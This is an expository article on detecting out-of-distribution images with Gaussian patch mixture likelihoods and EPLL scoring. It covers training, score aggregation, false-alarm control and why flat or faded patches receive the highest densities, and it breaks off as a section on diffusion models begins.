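# Detecting out-of-distribution images with patch likelihoods

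## What does it mean to flag an unfamiliar image by its density?

Out-of-distribution detection means deciding whether an input to a machine-learning system comes from the same source as the system's training data. For images, one approach is to learn a probability density from the training images and flag any new image with a low density. A patch mixture model learns a density for small squares of an image, often 8 by 8 pixels, rather than whole images. This density is usually a weighted sum of Gaussian (bell-shaped) densities, and its value for a patch is called the patch likelihood.

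### The detection task

An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories by giving each category a number between 0 and 1. Bishop (1995) explained in *Neural Networks* that these numbers stand for the probabilities of the categories given the input, so they always add up to one. A classifier for cats and dogs that receives a chest X-ray therefore divides the full probability between "cat" and "dog", and the split can be very uneven. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, cite several studies in which networks made confident predictions for unrecognisable or irrelevant images. More ordinary images can cause the same problem. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, point to an experiment in which a network put a handwritten digit in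 another class with high confidence after the digit was rotated.

Bishop also described a reject option, in which the classifier labels an input only when the largest probability reaches a threshold and passes doubtful cases to a human expert. This helps where two known categories overlap, because neither probability is then close to one. It does not catch the X-ray if the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.99. Liang and colleagues note that adding unfamiliar images to the training set does not solve the problem in general either, because the number of images one would have to add is unlimited.

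The usual remedy is a separate detector. An image is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same source as the training images and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it doesn't. Liang and colleagues define the task using two probability distributions, P and Q, over the same space of images. The network's training set comes from P, the test images come from a mixture of P and Q, and the detector must decide whether each test image came from P. The labels depend on the training set, so a photograph of a house number is OOD for a system trained on animals but ID for one trained on house numbers.

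Some detectors need category labels for the training images, but density methods need only the images, so they suit cases where labels are hard to get. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas et al., 2025) gives the example of microscope images of tissue, which only specialists can annotate. The paper treats tissue without tumours as ID and tissue with tumours as OOD, so that a detector can find tumours by flagging unusual images.

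### The density rule

The rule has three steps:

1. Choose a family of densities p(x) with adjustable parameters, and set the parameters so that the sum of log p(x) over the training images is as large as possible.
2. Choose a threshold ε.
3. Flag a new image x as OOD when log p(x) < ε.

The first step fits the density by maximum likelihood, which also makes it as close as possible to the unknown true density in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between distributions. The second step can use ID images held back from training to set the threshold ε so that, say, 95% of their densities lie above it. About one in twenty familiar images is then wrongly flagged.

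Nalisnick et al. and Ding et al. both trace the rule to Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994). Bishop asked how to show that a trained network would stay reliable in routine industrial use. He named novel inputs as an important source of error, described a way to quantify novelty, and tried it on a network that monitors oil flow in pipelines. In the same year, Roberts and Tarassenko grew a Gaussian mixture to represent the "normal" states of a system, set a novelty threshold on its density, and used it to detect epileptic seizures in medical recordings (*A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, 1994).

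The rule flags images in low-density regions because, if the density is accurate, those regions held few training examples and the classifier had little to learn from there. The rule works only if OOD images fall in such regions, which maximum likelihood does not guarantee. Fitting raises the density around the training images, and because the total probability is one, the density must be low over most of the remaining space. But the density can still be high at particular places there, and some very simple images do score higher than the training images.

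### Density and probability

Integrating a density over a region of possible images gives a probability, much as multiplying a weight per litre by a volume gives a weight. As Nalisnick and colleagues stress, the density at a single image cannot be interpreted as a probability.

A density can therefore exceed 1. Suppose a pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), always falls between 0.5 and 0.6, with every value in between equally likely. The total probability must be 1 and the interval is 0.1 wide, so the density inside it is 10. The natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, so the pixel's log-likelihood is about 2.3 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. An 8 by 8 patch of 64 such pixels, all independent, has a density of 10 to the power 64 and a log-likelihood of about 147 nats.

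Large positive log-likelihoods are normal for patch models. Zoran's doctoral thesis, *Natural Image Statistics for Human and Computer Vision* (2013), lists an average log-likelihood of 164.52 for a Gaussian mixture on 8 by 8 patches of photographs.

The log-likelihood also depends on the units of brightness. If the same pixels run from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1, every density shrinks by a factor of 255 per pixel. The log-likelihood then falls by about 5.5 nats per pixel, or 355 nats for the patch, and the 147 above becomes roughly −207. All patches of that size shift by the same amount, so their ranking does not change. Log-likelihoods can therefore be compared only on the same scale, and a threshold set on one scale cannot be used on another.

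### Gaussian mixtures and small patches

A Gaussian mixture model (GMM) is a density of the form

p(x) = Σₖ wₖ N(x; μₖ, Cₖ)

where x is the patch written as a vector of pixel values, and N(x; μₖ, Cₖ) is a Gaussian density with mean μₖ and covariance matrix Cₖ. The mean is the component's central patch. The covariance matrix records how much each pixel varies and how each pair of pixels varies together. The weights wₖ are positive and add up to one. Written out for a patch of D pixels, each Gaussian is

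N(x; μ, C) = (2π)^(−D/2) · det(C)^(−1/2) · exp(−½ (x − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − μ))

The exponential falls as the patch moves away from the mean, and falls fastest in the directions where the component spreads least. The determinant det(C) grows with the volume over which the component spreads, so a compact component has a higher peak than a diffuse one.

In *Natural Images, Gaussian Mixtures and Dead Leaves*, Zoran and Weiss (2012) explain the model by describing how to draw a patch from it. One picks a component at random, with probability wₖ for component k, then draws a patch from that component's Gaussian. They found that with two components, the Gaussians had nearly the same patterns of variation and differed mainly in overall strength, so one represented low-contrast patches and the other high-contrast ones. Larger mixtures added components for particular textures, and rarer components for edges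 with different textures on the two sides.

This variety matters because photographs are far from Gaussian. Differences between neighbouring pixels are mostly tiny but occasionally very large, and a single bell curve fits that pattern badly. In *From Learning Models of Natural Image Patches to Whole Image Restoration*, Zoran and Weiss (2011) compared patch models on the Berkeley Segmentation Database, a public collection of photographs, taking training and test patches from separate pictures. A single Gaussian averaged 91.89 on the test patches, compared with 164.52 for the mixture.

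Whole images are much harder to model in this way. Each component's covariance matrix has 2,080 distinct entries for a patch of 64 pixels, but would have about 500 billion for a greyscale photograph of one million pixels. Patches also provide far more training data. A photograph of 512 by 512 pixels is one training example for a whole-image model, but it contains 4,096 separate 8 by 8 patches, or 255,025 if they may overlap. Overlapping patches share most of their pixels, so they provide less information than the same number of independent examples. There are still easily enough to train a mixture like the one in Zoran's thesis, which has 200 components and used two million training patches.

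Zoran warns against calling the patch problem easy. In his view, small patches only make it feasible, since the number of possible patches is still enormous. With 256 grey levels, an 8 by 8 patch can take about 10^154 different forms, nearly all of them noise. A patch density also holds no information about how distant parts of a picture fit together, and scoring a whole image requires combining the scores of its patches, for instance by averaging them.

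### Datasets and measures

Most tests of density-based detection train a model on one public dataset and use another, with images of the same size, as the OOD set. Three pairs recur:

- CIFAR-10 with SVHN. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, all small colour photographs in ten classes such as dogs, horses and trucks. SVHN consists of colour photographs of house numbers. Images in both are 32 by 32 pixels.
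- CIFAR-10 with CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities' faces. Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021), in *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, shrank these to 32 by 32 pixels to match.
- Fashion-MNIST with MNIST. These are greyscale pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, of clothing in the first case and handwritten digits in the second.

For whole images researchers often report bits per dimension (BPD), which is the negative log-likelihood in bits divided by the number of pixel values. With the log-likelihood in nats and D pixel values,

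BPD = −log p(x) / (D · ln 2)

A lower BPD means a more likely image. Zhang and colleagues explain that an ideal compressor built on the model would store an image x in about −log₂ p(x) bits. A pixel value with 256 equally likely levels would take 8 bits. Nalisnick and colleagues trained a neural density model called Glow on CIFAR-10 and measured 3.464 BPD on its test images. Each image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, one per pixel and colour channel, so this is about 10,600 bits, or 7,400 nats, per image. Pixel levels are whole numbers but the density is continuous, so the team added a little noise to the images during training. This approximates integrating the density over a small region and brings the result closer to a true probability.

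AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random OOD image is ranked as more unusual than a random ID image. Suppose that three ID images have log-likelihoods of 120, 110 and 90, and two OOD images have 100 and 60. The OOD image has the lower value in five of the six possible ID-OOD pairs, all except 100 against 90. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

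If the two OOD images had scored 130 and 125 instead, the AUROC would be 0 because the scores would separate the groups perfectly but in the wrong order. Reversing the rule would fix this, but someone could decide to do so only if they already knew which OOD images to expect.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still perform poorly in use, because AUROC averages over all thresholds and a working system has to use one. Liang and colleagues tested a score based on a classifier's confidence rather than on density, with CIFAR-10 as the ID set and crops from another photograph collection, TinyImageNet, as the OOD set. The score reached an AUROC of 0.953, but the threshold that accepted 95% of the ID images also accepted 34.7% of the OOD images.

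### Three kinds of unfamiliarity

An image can be unlike the training data in different ways. First, its pixels can be corrupted. The scene may be ordinary, but a sensor fault, noise, blur or fading has changed the recorded values. The extreme case is an image of pure random noise, which Liang and colleagues include among their OOD sets.

A clean picture can also be unusual in its texture, as a close-up of bark or woven cloth would be for a model trained on faces. Ding and colleagues use the Textures dataset for such images and everyday photographs as the ID set.

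Unfamiliar objects made of ordinary texture are harder to detect. A fox is a new animal to a model trained on dogs, but its fur, the grass around it and the edges between them all have close counterparts in the training set. Liang and colleagues built a test of this kind by splitting CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10, into CIFAR-80 for training and CIFAR-20 for the OOD set.

Zhang and colleagues distinguish local features, such as strokes and texture, from non-local ones, which determine what the picture shows. A convincing image must have both. When they generated images from a neural density model that predicts each pixel only from nearby pixels, the results were locally consistent but showed nothing recognisable. An 8 by 8 patch likewise captures only local features. Noise and strange textures change the patches themselves, but a new object may only rearrange familiar ones.

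A density over whole images can also have this problem. Ding and colleagues argue that comparing images pixel by pixel groups them by colour, brightness and texture, and that shifting an object sideways can put two pictures of the same thing far apart. The standard dataset pairs don't isolate the three kinds either. SVHN differs from CIFAR-10 in both its objects and its surfaces, so a detector that separates the two datasets may be responding to either difference.

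## How does a patch mixture model score a whole image?

A patch mixture assigns a density to one small square, but a detector has to accept or reject a whole image. The usual way to score the whole image from its patches is the expected patch log likelihood (EPLL), which Zoran and Weiss introduced in 2011. They designed it to restore damaged photographs by removing noise and blur or filling in missing pixels, not to detect unfamiliar images. The deepinv software demonstration *Expected Patch Log Likelihood (EPLL) for Denoising and Inpainting* still uses it for restoration, with a mixture trained on about 50 million patches.

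### Training the mixture

Before fitting the mixture, Zoran and Weiss subtracted each training patch's mean brightness from it, according to Zoran's thesis, which reprints the 2011 paper. Hurault, Ehret and Arias (2018), who rebuilt the method in *EPLL*, explain that patches differ more in mean brightness than in anything else, so removing it helps the mixture capture other structure.

Subtracting a patch's mean makes its 64 pixel values add up to zero. Any 63 of them then determine the last one, so the density has to be computed in 63 dimensions. In all 64, the covariance matrix would have a determinant of zero and the Gaussian formula would fail.

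The subtraction also makes the score independent of overall brightness. Adding 0.2 to every pixel leaves each patch's score unchanged, as long as no pixel reaches the limit of the scale. Multiplying every pixel by a factor also changes the contrast, which does affect the score.

Each of the 200 components has a full covariance matrix and a mean of zero. Zoran and Weiss also trained mixtures with free means, and all the means ended up very close to zero. A component with zero mean can still describe an edge if its covariance matrix has a large variance along a pattern that is dark on one side and light on the other. Patches drawn from that component contain the pattern in varying strengths.

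The training patches aren't labelled with the components they came from, which makes the mixture harder to fit. Expectation-maximisation therefore alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the parameters. The version that Hurault and colleagues describe starts from random labels.

1. The expectation step computes, for each patch xᵢ and each component k, the probability that the component produced the patch:

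γᵢₖ = wₖ N(xᵢ; 0, Cₖ) / Σⱼ wⱼ N(xᵢ; 0, Cⱼ)

2. The maximisation step re-estimates the components, with these probabilities as weights. For n training patches,

wₖ = (1/n) Σᵢ γᵢₖ and Cₖ = Σᵢ γᵢₖ xᵢxᵢᵀ / Σᵢ γᵢₖ

Suppose that, for a given patch, weight times density is 6 for one component, 2 for another and negligible for the rest. The patch then counts as three quarters of an example for the first component and one quarter for the second. Each round never lowers the likelihood of the training patches, and the procedure stops when the likelihood has almost stopped rising. The result can depend on the random start because the procedure may end at a local maximum.

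Training took Zoran and Weiss about 30 hours, and it took Hurault and colleagues about as long with two million patches from a different set of photographs. The heaviest component in the latter mixture had a weight of 0.10 and very little variance in any direction, so it covers nearly flat patches. Many components looked alike, so Hurault and colleagues also tried smaller mixtures. Cutting the number of components from 200 to 50 made denoised images 0.07 to 0.45 decibels worse, depending on the noise level.

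### Likelihood and denoising

Zoran and Weiss compared the mixture with three other simple models, besides the single Gaussian, on the same test patches. In the table below, the second column is the average log-likelihood in nats. The other two measure how well each model removed noise, by the peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, which is higher when the result is closer to the clean original.

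| Model | Log-likelihood | Denoising single patches | Denoising whole images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent pixels | 78.26 | 24.43 | 25.26 |
| Single Gaussian | 91.89 | 26.81 | 27.71 |
| PCA | 114.24 | 28.38 | 29.42 |
| ICA | 115.86 | 28.49 | 29.53 |
| Gaussian mixture | 164.52 | 30.29 | 29.85 |

The independent-pixel model gives each pixel its own variance and ignores all relations between pixels. PCA (principal component analysis) describes a patch by its strength along 64 uncorrelated patterns, and here each strength has a sharply peaked density with heavy tails. ICA (independent component analysis) rotates those patterns to maximize the likelihood.

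All three columns rank the models in the same order, which was the main finding. Models that assign a higher density to clean patches also reconstruct noisy patches more accurately. However, the sizes of the gains do not match. The mixture's log-likelihood is almost 49 nats higher than ICA's, but its result on whole images is only 0.32 decibels better.

The comparison also favoured the mixture by giving it more training data. According to their supplement, Zoran and Weiss trained the simpler models on 50,000 patches, a fortieth of what the mixture received. In the follow-up study in his thesis, Zoran sampled the training patches for every model from a set of millions, and the mixture still outperformed these four, so the extra data alone doesn't explain its advantage.

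These results support using the mixture to describe ordinary patches. They provide little evidence about detection, because a detector must give low scores to unfamiliar images, and every test patch came from the same collection of photographs as the training patches.

### The expected patch log-likelihood

To score a whole image x, Zoran and Weiss add up the log-likelihoods of all its overlapping patches:

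EPLL(x) = Σᵢ log p(Pᵢx)

Here Pᵢ is a matrix that cuts out the patch at position i, and EPLL stands for expected patch log-likelihood. Dividing the sum by the number of patches gives the expected log-likelihood of a patch chosen at random from the image. This average is more convenient than the sum for detection because it allows comparison between images of different sizes.

The EPLL differs from the log-probability of the image because overlapping patches count some pixels more than once. If an image has three independent pixels a, b and c, and each patch is two neighbouring pixels, the sum over both patches is log p(a) + 2 log p(b) + log p(c), so the middle pixel counts twice. With 8 by 8 patches, a pixel in the interior of an image counts 64 times and a pixel in the corner counts once.

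Dividing the total by 64 would not solve this, because the patches also count the relations between pixels repeatedly, some more often than others. Two adjacent pixels in the interior share 56 patches, two at opposite corners of a patch share only that one, and pixels further apart share none. The EPLL does not define a probability over images, as Hurault and colleagues note, so it cannot be converted into bits per dimension and compared with the values for whole-image models. Using non-overlapping tiles would count each pixel only once, but the score would ignore how neighbouring tiles fit together and would change if the grid moved by a pixel.

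A detector needs only a ranking, so it can work without a true probability. Using the EPLL for detection does remove a safeguard, though. In restoration the score is one of two terms. Given a damaged image y, the method looks for the image x that minimises

(λ/2) ‖Ax − y‖² − EPLL(x)

where A describes the damage, such as a blur, and λ sets the balance between the terms. The first term holds the result close to the observed picture. Without it, the best solution would be a completely flat image, since a flat patch lies at the peak of every component. A detector uses the EPLL alone, with nothing to offset this preference.

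### A worked example

A mixture with two components is enough to show how the scores behave. Brightness runs from 0 to 1, and after mean removal each patch has 63 dimensions. The smooth component has weight 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.02 in every direction. The textured component has weight 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.15. If r² is the sum of a patch's squared values, a component with weight w and standard deviation σ contributes

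log w − 63 log σ − (63/2) log 2π − r²/(2σ²)

A flat patch has r² = 0. A typical patch from a component has r² close to 63σ², so the last term is about −31.5. The results in nats are:

- flat patch: 188
- typical smooth patch: 157
- typical textured patch: 29
- random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3: −66

In each case, one component supplies almost all of the density, and larger mixtures behave similarly. *The Student-t Mixture as a Natural Image Patch Prior* (van den Oord and Schrauwen, 2014) reports that a Gaussian mixture had an average log-likelihood of 152.86 nats on held-out patches, and 152.66 when only the best component for each patch was counted. A patch's score therefore depends on how compact its best component is and how far the patch lies from that component's centre.

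Compactness strongly affects the scores because, in 63 dimensions, even a moderate difference in standard deviation adds up to a large difference in density. The two kinds of normal patch are 128 nats apart, more than the 95 nats between normal texture and noise. Real components have different variances in different directions, so their scores spread more evenly than these four values.

### Combining the patch scores

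An image of 256 by 256 pixels has 249 × 249 = 62,001 overlapping patches. The image's score can be the average of the patch scores, the lowest one, or a low quantile, such as the value below which 5% of them fall. The table compares these choices for five images under the two-component mixture. "Strong noise" is the noise from the list above, and "faint noise" has a standard deviation of 0.02. The lowest scores are rough because the calculation treats the patches as independent.

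| Image | Average | 5% quantile | Lowest patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, 70% smooth and 30% textured | 118 | 24 | about 0 |
| The same, strong noise in 10% of patches | 100 | −64 | about −160 |
| The same, strong noise in 2% of patches | 115 | 22 | about −150 |
| The same, faint noise everywhere | 96 | 23 | about 0 |
| Normal, wholly textured | 29 | 19 | about 0 |

The average patch score fails when normal images vary in how much texture they have. Strong noise in a tenth of the patches lowers the average from 118 to 100, but a normal picture of gravel or leaves could average 29. A threshold low enough to accept that picture would also accept the damaged one. The 5% quantile separates the two easily if the noise covers more than 5% of the patches. If it covers only 2%, the quantile barely changes, and only the lowest patch score reveals the noise.

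Faint noise over the whole image exposes the opposite weakness. It lowers the log-likelihood of each smooth patch by about 31 nats but hardly affects the textured patches, which already vary much more than the noise does. The low quantile and the lowest patch score both come from the textured part of the image, so neither changes much. The average falls by 22 nats, which would be enough to detect the noise in a factory where all pictures show the same kind of surface, but not in a varied collection of photographs.

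The lowest patch likelihood is also the least robust of the three scores. One unusual but harmless detail, such as a reflection, can cause the whole image to be rejected, and the score typically falls as images get larger.

A fourth option is to keep all the patch scores and map them by position. *Image Anomalies* (Ehret, Davy and colleagues, 2018), a review of detection methods, uses the term saliency map for any such picture of how rare each part of an image is. The map shows where the problem lies, which matters for a scratch on a product or a lesion in a scan. Its outlines are blurred because one faulty pixel affects up to 64 overlapping patches. Deciding whether to accept the image still requires a threshold.

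None of these methods adds information about structure larger than a patch. Hurault and colleagues call this locality a flaw of patch models and denoise images at several sizes to reduce it. The same idea would work for scoring, since an 8 by 8 patch of an image at half size covers 16 by 16 pixels of the original. Other models stack patch mixtures in layers.

### Thresholds and false alarms

If the detector gives each image a single score, we can set the threshold using held-out normal images, as with any density rule. This works however the score combines the patch likelihoods.

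A map requires a decision at every position, so even a small error rate can produce many false alarms. If the threshold wrongly flags one normal patch in a thousand, a normal image with 62,001 patches produces about 62 false alarms. Rejecting an image for a single alarm would exclude almost every varied photograph.

Ehret and colleagues recommend controlling the number of false alarms per image instead of the rate per patch. For a patch with score s, the number of false alarms (NFA) is

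NFA = N × P(a normal patch scores s or lower)

where N is the number of patches tested. The detector flags the patch if its NFA is at most ε, the number of false alarms per image that the user will tolerate. With N = 62,001 and ε = 1, a patch must be so unusual that only one normal patch in 62,001 would score as low.

A normal image then produces at most ε false alarms on average, because each of its N patches has a chance of at most ε/N of raising one, and the expected total is the sum of these chances. This holds even if the patches depend on one another, which matters because two patches one pixel apart share 56 of their 64 pixels. The dependence tends to make false alarms cluster, so that many images have none and a few have several.

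The stricter rule still flags the noise patch in the worked example. Lowering the false alarm rate from one in a thousand to one in 62,001 lowers the threshold from about 12 nats to about 2, but the patch scores −66, far below both. Anomalies closer to normal texture would be easier to miss.

In practice, the probability in the formula is hard to know. The 10,000 test patches in Zoran and Weiss's comparison would be too few to estimate it directly, because probably none of them would fall below a threshold that only one patch in 62,001 crosses. One can instead calculate it from the model. If a patch comes from a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance C, its squared Mahalanobis distance (x − μ)ᵀC⁻¹(x − μ) follows a chi-squared distribution, whose tail is known exactly. For patches after mean removal, this distribution has 63 degrees of freedom. The calculation relies on the Gaussian being accurate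 far from its centre, where there are few data to check it. If real patches fall far from the centre more often than the model predicts, the true number of false alarms will exceed ε.

The guarantee also applies only to the average over all normal images. In the worked example, all the low scores come from textured patches. With a rate of one in a thousand across the whole collection, a wholly textured image would produce about 207 false alarms rather than 62, while a wholly smooth image would produce practically none. Setting ε to 1 reduces the 207 to about 3, which is still above the average for all normal images. Ehret and colleagues similarly conclude that probabilistic models of the background work well for uniform material such as textiles or smooth painted surfaces, but not for images in general.

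Other papers apply the same remedy to different densities. *A Multi-Scale A Contrario method for Unsupervised Image Anomaly Detection* (2021) computes the NFA from Mahalanobis distances between filter responses and their normal values. A second version marks suspicious pixels with a looser threshold, then looks for unusual concentrations of them. This can reveal a defect whose individual pixels are only slightly odd. Applying it to overlapping patches would need care, because their alarms cluster even in normal images. *U-Flow* (2022) uses the NFA with a normalizing flow, a neural density model that transforms its input into simple independent variables. Neither paper tests patch mixtures, but the NFA rule needs only a score and its distribution on normal data.

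### Mixtures with heavier tails

Real patches do stray further than Gaussian components predict. Deledalle, Parameswaran and Nguyen (2018), in *Image denoising with generalized Gaussian mixture model patch priors*, projected 200,000 clean patches onto six directions of one component in a trained mixture. In some directions the values formed a bell curve, but in others they had a sharp peak and heavy tails. Their remedy is the generalised Gaussian, in which the density of a value t along each direction is proportional to

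exp(−(|t|/λ)^ν)

The parameter λ sets the width of the density and ν sets its shape. Each direction of each component has its own λ and ν. The density is Gaussian when ν = 2 and Laplace, with a sharper peak and heavier tails, when ν = 1. Doubling a deviation doubles the number of nats it subtracts from the log density when ν = 1, and quadruples it when ν = 2.

Deledalle and colleagues found that this mixture fits patches better than the Gaussian version and denoises images better on average. It requires more computation, because choosing the right component for a noisy patch involves integrals that generally have no closed form. They developed fast approximations for these integrals. A detector that scores images without denoising them avoids the integrals, so it would need less extra computation than restoration does.

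Van den Oord and Schrauwen replaced the Gaussians with Student-t densities, another family with heavy tails. To sample a patch from a Student-t component, one can draw a patch from a Gaussian and divide all of it by the square root of a single random positive number. This changes the patch's contrast but not its pattern, so one component can cover the same texture at many levels of contrast. A Gaussian mixture needs several components to do this, with covariance matrices that are nearly scaled copies of each other.

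The number of degrees of freedom controls how widely the contrast varies. Small values allow a wide range, and very large ones make the distribution nearly Gaussian. In a trained mixture of 128 components, the fitted values ran from almost 0 to about 15, so some textures vary in contrast much more than others. The Student-t mixture averaged 154.51 nats on held-out patches, compared with 152.86 for the Gaussian mixture. These two numbers are comparable because they come from the same test, but neither is comparable with the 164.52 of Zoran and Weiss.

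A heavier tail would reduce false alarms on normal patches with unusually strong contrast, but it would also make noise stand out less. In the worked example, noise with twice the standard deviation of normal texture scores 95 nats lower than the texture. If the textured component were a Student-t density with five degrees of freedom and the same scale, the gap would shrink to about 45 nats. Van den Oord and Schrauwen expect their Student-t mixture to generalise better to new levels of contrast, though perhaps not to unseen textures. That could suit a detector meant to flag new textures and ignore changes in lighting, but they tested the mixture on image compression, not on detection.

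## Why do flat and faded patches get the highest likelihood?

Flat patches are very common in pictures. To illustrate their restoration method, Zoran and Weiss counted how often each distinct patch occurs in one training image. The flat patch occurs 12,477 times and the next most common patch 40 times. A probability estimated from these counts would be about 312 times as high for the flat patch as for the next most common one, a difference of 5.7 nats in log probability.

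Any accurate model of that image must therefore give flat patches a high likelihood. A Gaussian mixture also gives them a high likelihood because its components are bell-shaped. This shape makes the density of any patch rise as the patch loses contrast, even if no training image contains anything like the faded result.

### Fading always raises the score

Take a component with mean zero and covariance matrix C, and multiply a patch x by a factor a between 0 and 1. Its log density becomes

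log N(ax; 0, C) = log N(0; 0, C) − ½ a² q, where q = xᵀC⁻¹x

Here q is the patch's squared Mahalanobis distance from the flat patch, which is positive unless the patch is flat. Multiplying the patch by a raises the log density by ½(1 − a²)q. Every component's density rises in this way, and all the weights are positive, so the mixture's density rises too. It is highest at a = 0, where the patch is flat.

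The same result holds for whole images. Fading an image towards a uniform grey m replaces each pixel value v with m + a(v − m). Subtracting each patch's mean brightness removes m and leaves the original mean-free patch multiplied by a. Every patch that was not already flat scores higher, so the image's average score rises, and neither its lowest score nor any quantile can fall. A patch mixture that rejects only images scoring below a threshold will therefore accept every faded copy of an image it accepts, down to plain grey. A fogged lens fades a picture in roughly this way, so this kind of detector cannot detect it.

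The proof requires every component to have a mean of zero. A component with a nonzero mean peaks away from zero, so fading a patch can lower its density under that component. When Zoran and Weiss let the means vary, the learned means were very close to zero, so exceptions should be rare in practice. Fading also raises a patch's likelihood under zero-mean mixtures of heavier-tailed distributions, such as Student-t and generalised Gaussians, because their densities fall steadily along every straight line away from the centre.

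A typical 63-dimensional patch from a Gaussian component has q close to 63. Halving its contrast therefore adds ½ × ¾ × 63, or about 24 nats, to its log-likelihood. Cutting the contrast by 10% adds about 6 nats, and removing all of it adds 31.5.

The gain can be larger in a mixture because a more compact component may fit the faded patch better. In the two-component example, fading a typical textured patch to 13% of its contrast turns it into a typical smooth patch and raises its log-likelihood by 128 nats.

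### Blur is a different operation

A blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. This weakens fine patterns a lot and broad ones only slightly, so no single factor a describes the change, and the proof does not cover blurring.

Blurring can lower the density. Suppose a component describes sharp edges, in which a broad pattern and a fine pattern always appear with nearly equal strength. Its standard deviation is 1 in the direction where both strengths grow together and 0.05 in the direction where they differ. A patch with strengths (1, 1) has q = 2. A blur that halves the fine pattern changes the strengths to (1, 0.5). The two strengths now differ far more than is typical for this component, so q rises to about 51 and the log density falls by about 25 nats. Another component may fit the blurred edge better, but it won't necessarily make up the whole loss.

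Blurring also spreads edges into neighbouring patches that used to be flat, which lowers their scores. But a blur strong enough to erase all detail leaves a flat image, which has the highest possible score. Extreme blur must therefore raise an image's score under a patch mixture, but a mild blur can raise or lower it. Most photographs probably score higher after a mild blur because it removes fine texture, but this has to be measured.

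### Peak density and typical density

A Gaussian component's log density is q/2 higher at its centre than at x. For patches drawn from the component, q has a chi-squared distribution with mean d, the number of dimensions. The gap therefore averages d/2 nats for these patches, or 31.5 nats when d = 63.

The gap also varies little from one sample to the next. The standard deviation of q is √(2d), or about 11.2, so most samples have a q between 41 and 85. They form a shell around the flat patch, with hardly any near the patch itself. This shell is the component's typical set, the region where nearly all its samples fall, and the flat patch lies outside it despite having the highest density.

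A typical patch at half contrast has q close to 16. A standard bound on the chi-squared distribution shows that fewer than one in 500 million samples from the same component are that close to the centre. Yet its log-likelihood is 24 nats higher than that of a typical sample.

The density is highest in the middle, but the middle holds almost no probability, because probability is density multiplied by volume. Halving the radius of a ball in 63 dimensions divides its volume by 2^63, or about 9 × 10^18. The density at the peak is higher than at a typical sample by a factor of only e^31.5, or about 5 × 10^13, which is far too small to make up for the lost volume.

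The same reasoning explains how textured patches can be common yet have low densities. In a mixture, a patch comes from component k with probability wₖ, however widely that component spreads. A compact component has a high density because its probability is concentrated in a small volume, while a textured component spreads its probability over so many different patches that each has a low density. In Hurault and colleagues' mixture, the nearly flat component had a weight of only 0.10, so the other components account for 90% of the patches.

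Zoran and Weiss's count has the same limitation. It measures how often one exact pattern occurs, and a textured patch seldom repeats exactly. A picture can be full of gravel even though no single patch of gravel occurs more than a few times.

### Restored images that are too smooth

The usual goal in restoration is to find the peak of the posterior, which is the distribution of possible clean images given a damaged one. Like the peak of a Gaussian component, this most probable image is smoother than the images the distribution usually produces.

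For one component and one noisy patch, suppose a pattern's strength has variance v in clean patches and the noise adds variance s². The most probable clean strength is then the observed strength multiplied by v/(v + s²). If v equals s², this halves the observed strength, and over many patches the restored strengths have a variance of only v/2. If v is a tenth of s², they keep about 9% of the original variance. Fine texture usually has a low variance, so it loses the largest share.

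Drawing a random sample from the posterior avoids this. The sample is the shrunken strength plus a random amount with variance vs²/(v + s²). This variance and the variance of the shrunken strength add up to v, so the sampled patches vary as much as clean ones.

Friedman and Weiss (2021), in *Posterior Sampling for Image Restoration using Explicit Patch Priors*, extended this from single patches to whole images. They trained a mixture of 200 Gaussians on five million 8 by 8 pixel colour patches from the Berkeley photographs. Overlapping patches depend on one another, so their method splits them into several grids of non-overlapping patches and keeps a separate copy of the image for each grid. It then cycles through the grids, sampling every patch in each one given the damaged image and the copies for neighbouring grids. The method increases a penalty on differences between the copies until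 they agree. The final image is a sample from the distribution defined by the EPLL restoration cost.

Replacing each random draw with a maximisation turns the same procedure into a search for the most probable image. Both versions use the same patch mixture, so comparing them isolates the effect of this change. Friedman and Weiss tested both on 68 photographs. In the table, PSNR is the peak signal-to-noise ratio used earlier, where higher is better. NIQE measures how far an image's local statistics are from those of natural images, so lower is better. The clean photographs had an average NIQE of 3.1.

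| Damage | PSNR, most probable | PSNR, sample | NIQE, most probable | NIQE, sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, level 15 | 33.6 | 32.1 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Noise, level 25 | 30.8 | 29.5 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Noise, level 50 | 27.4 | 26.8 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Blur, scale 1 | 31.5 | 30.4 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Blur, scale 2 | 26.9 | 26.5 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Blur, elliptical | 28.2 | 27.6 | 5.4 | 4.4 |

The most probable images looked blurrier than the samples, yet they had higher EPLL scores in all the results Friedman and Weiss displayed. In one large photograph, the most probable image lost the roof tiles that the sample kept. A detector using the EPLL would therefore rank the image without the tiles as more normal.

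The most probable images are also closer to the originals by PSNR than samples are. A sample's added texture has realistic statistics, but its details are partly random, so they do not match the original pixel by pixel. Averaging 20 samples cancelled these random details, which made the image blurrier again and raised the PSNR.

The NIQE results for noise are weaker evidence than those for blur, because the differences are 0.2 or 0.3, while scores varied between photographs with a standard deviation of about 0.6. At the two lower noise levels, the samples scored slightly better than the clean photographs. At high noise levels, the samples contained visible artefacts, which Friedman and Weiss attribute to the small size of the patches.

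### High-density images under whole-image models

The fading proof relies on components centred on the flat patch. Neural models of whole images have no such centre, so whether they favour flat and faded images has to be tested experimentally. The evidence comes mainly from diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and generate new ones by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step.

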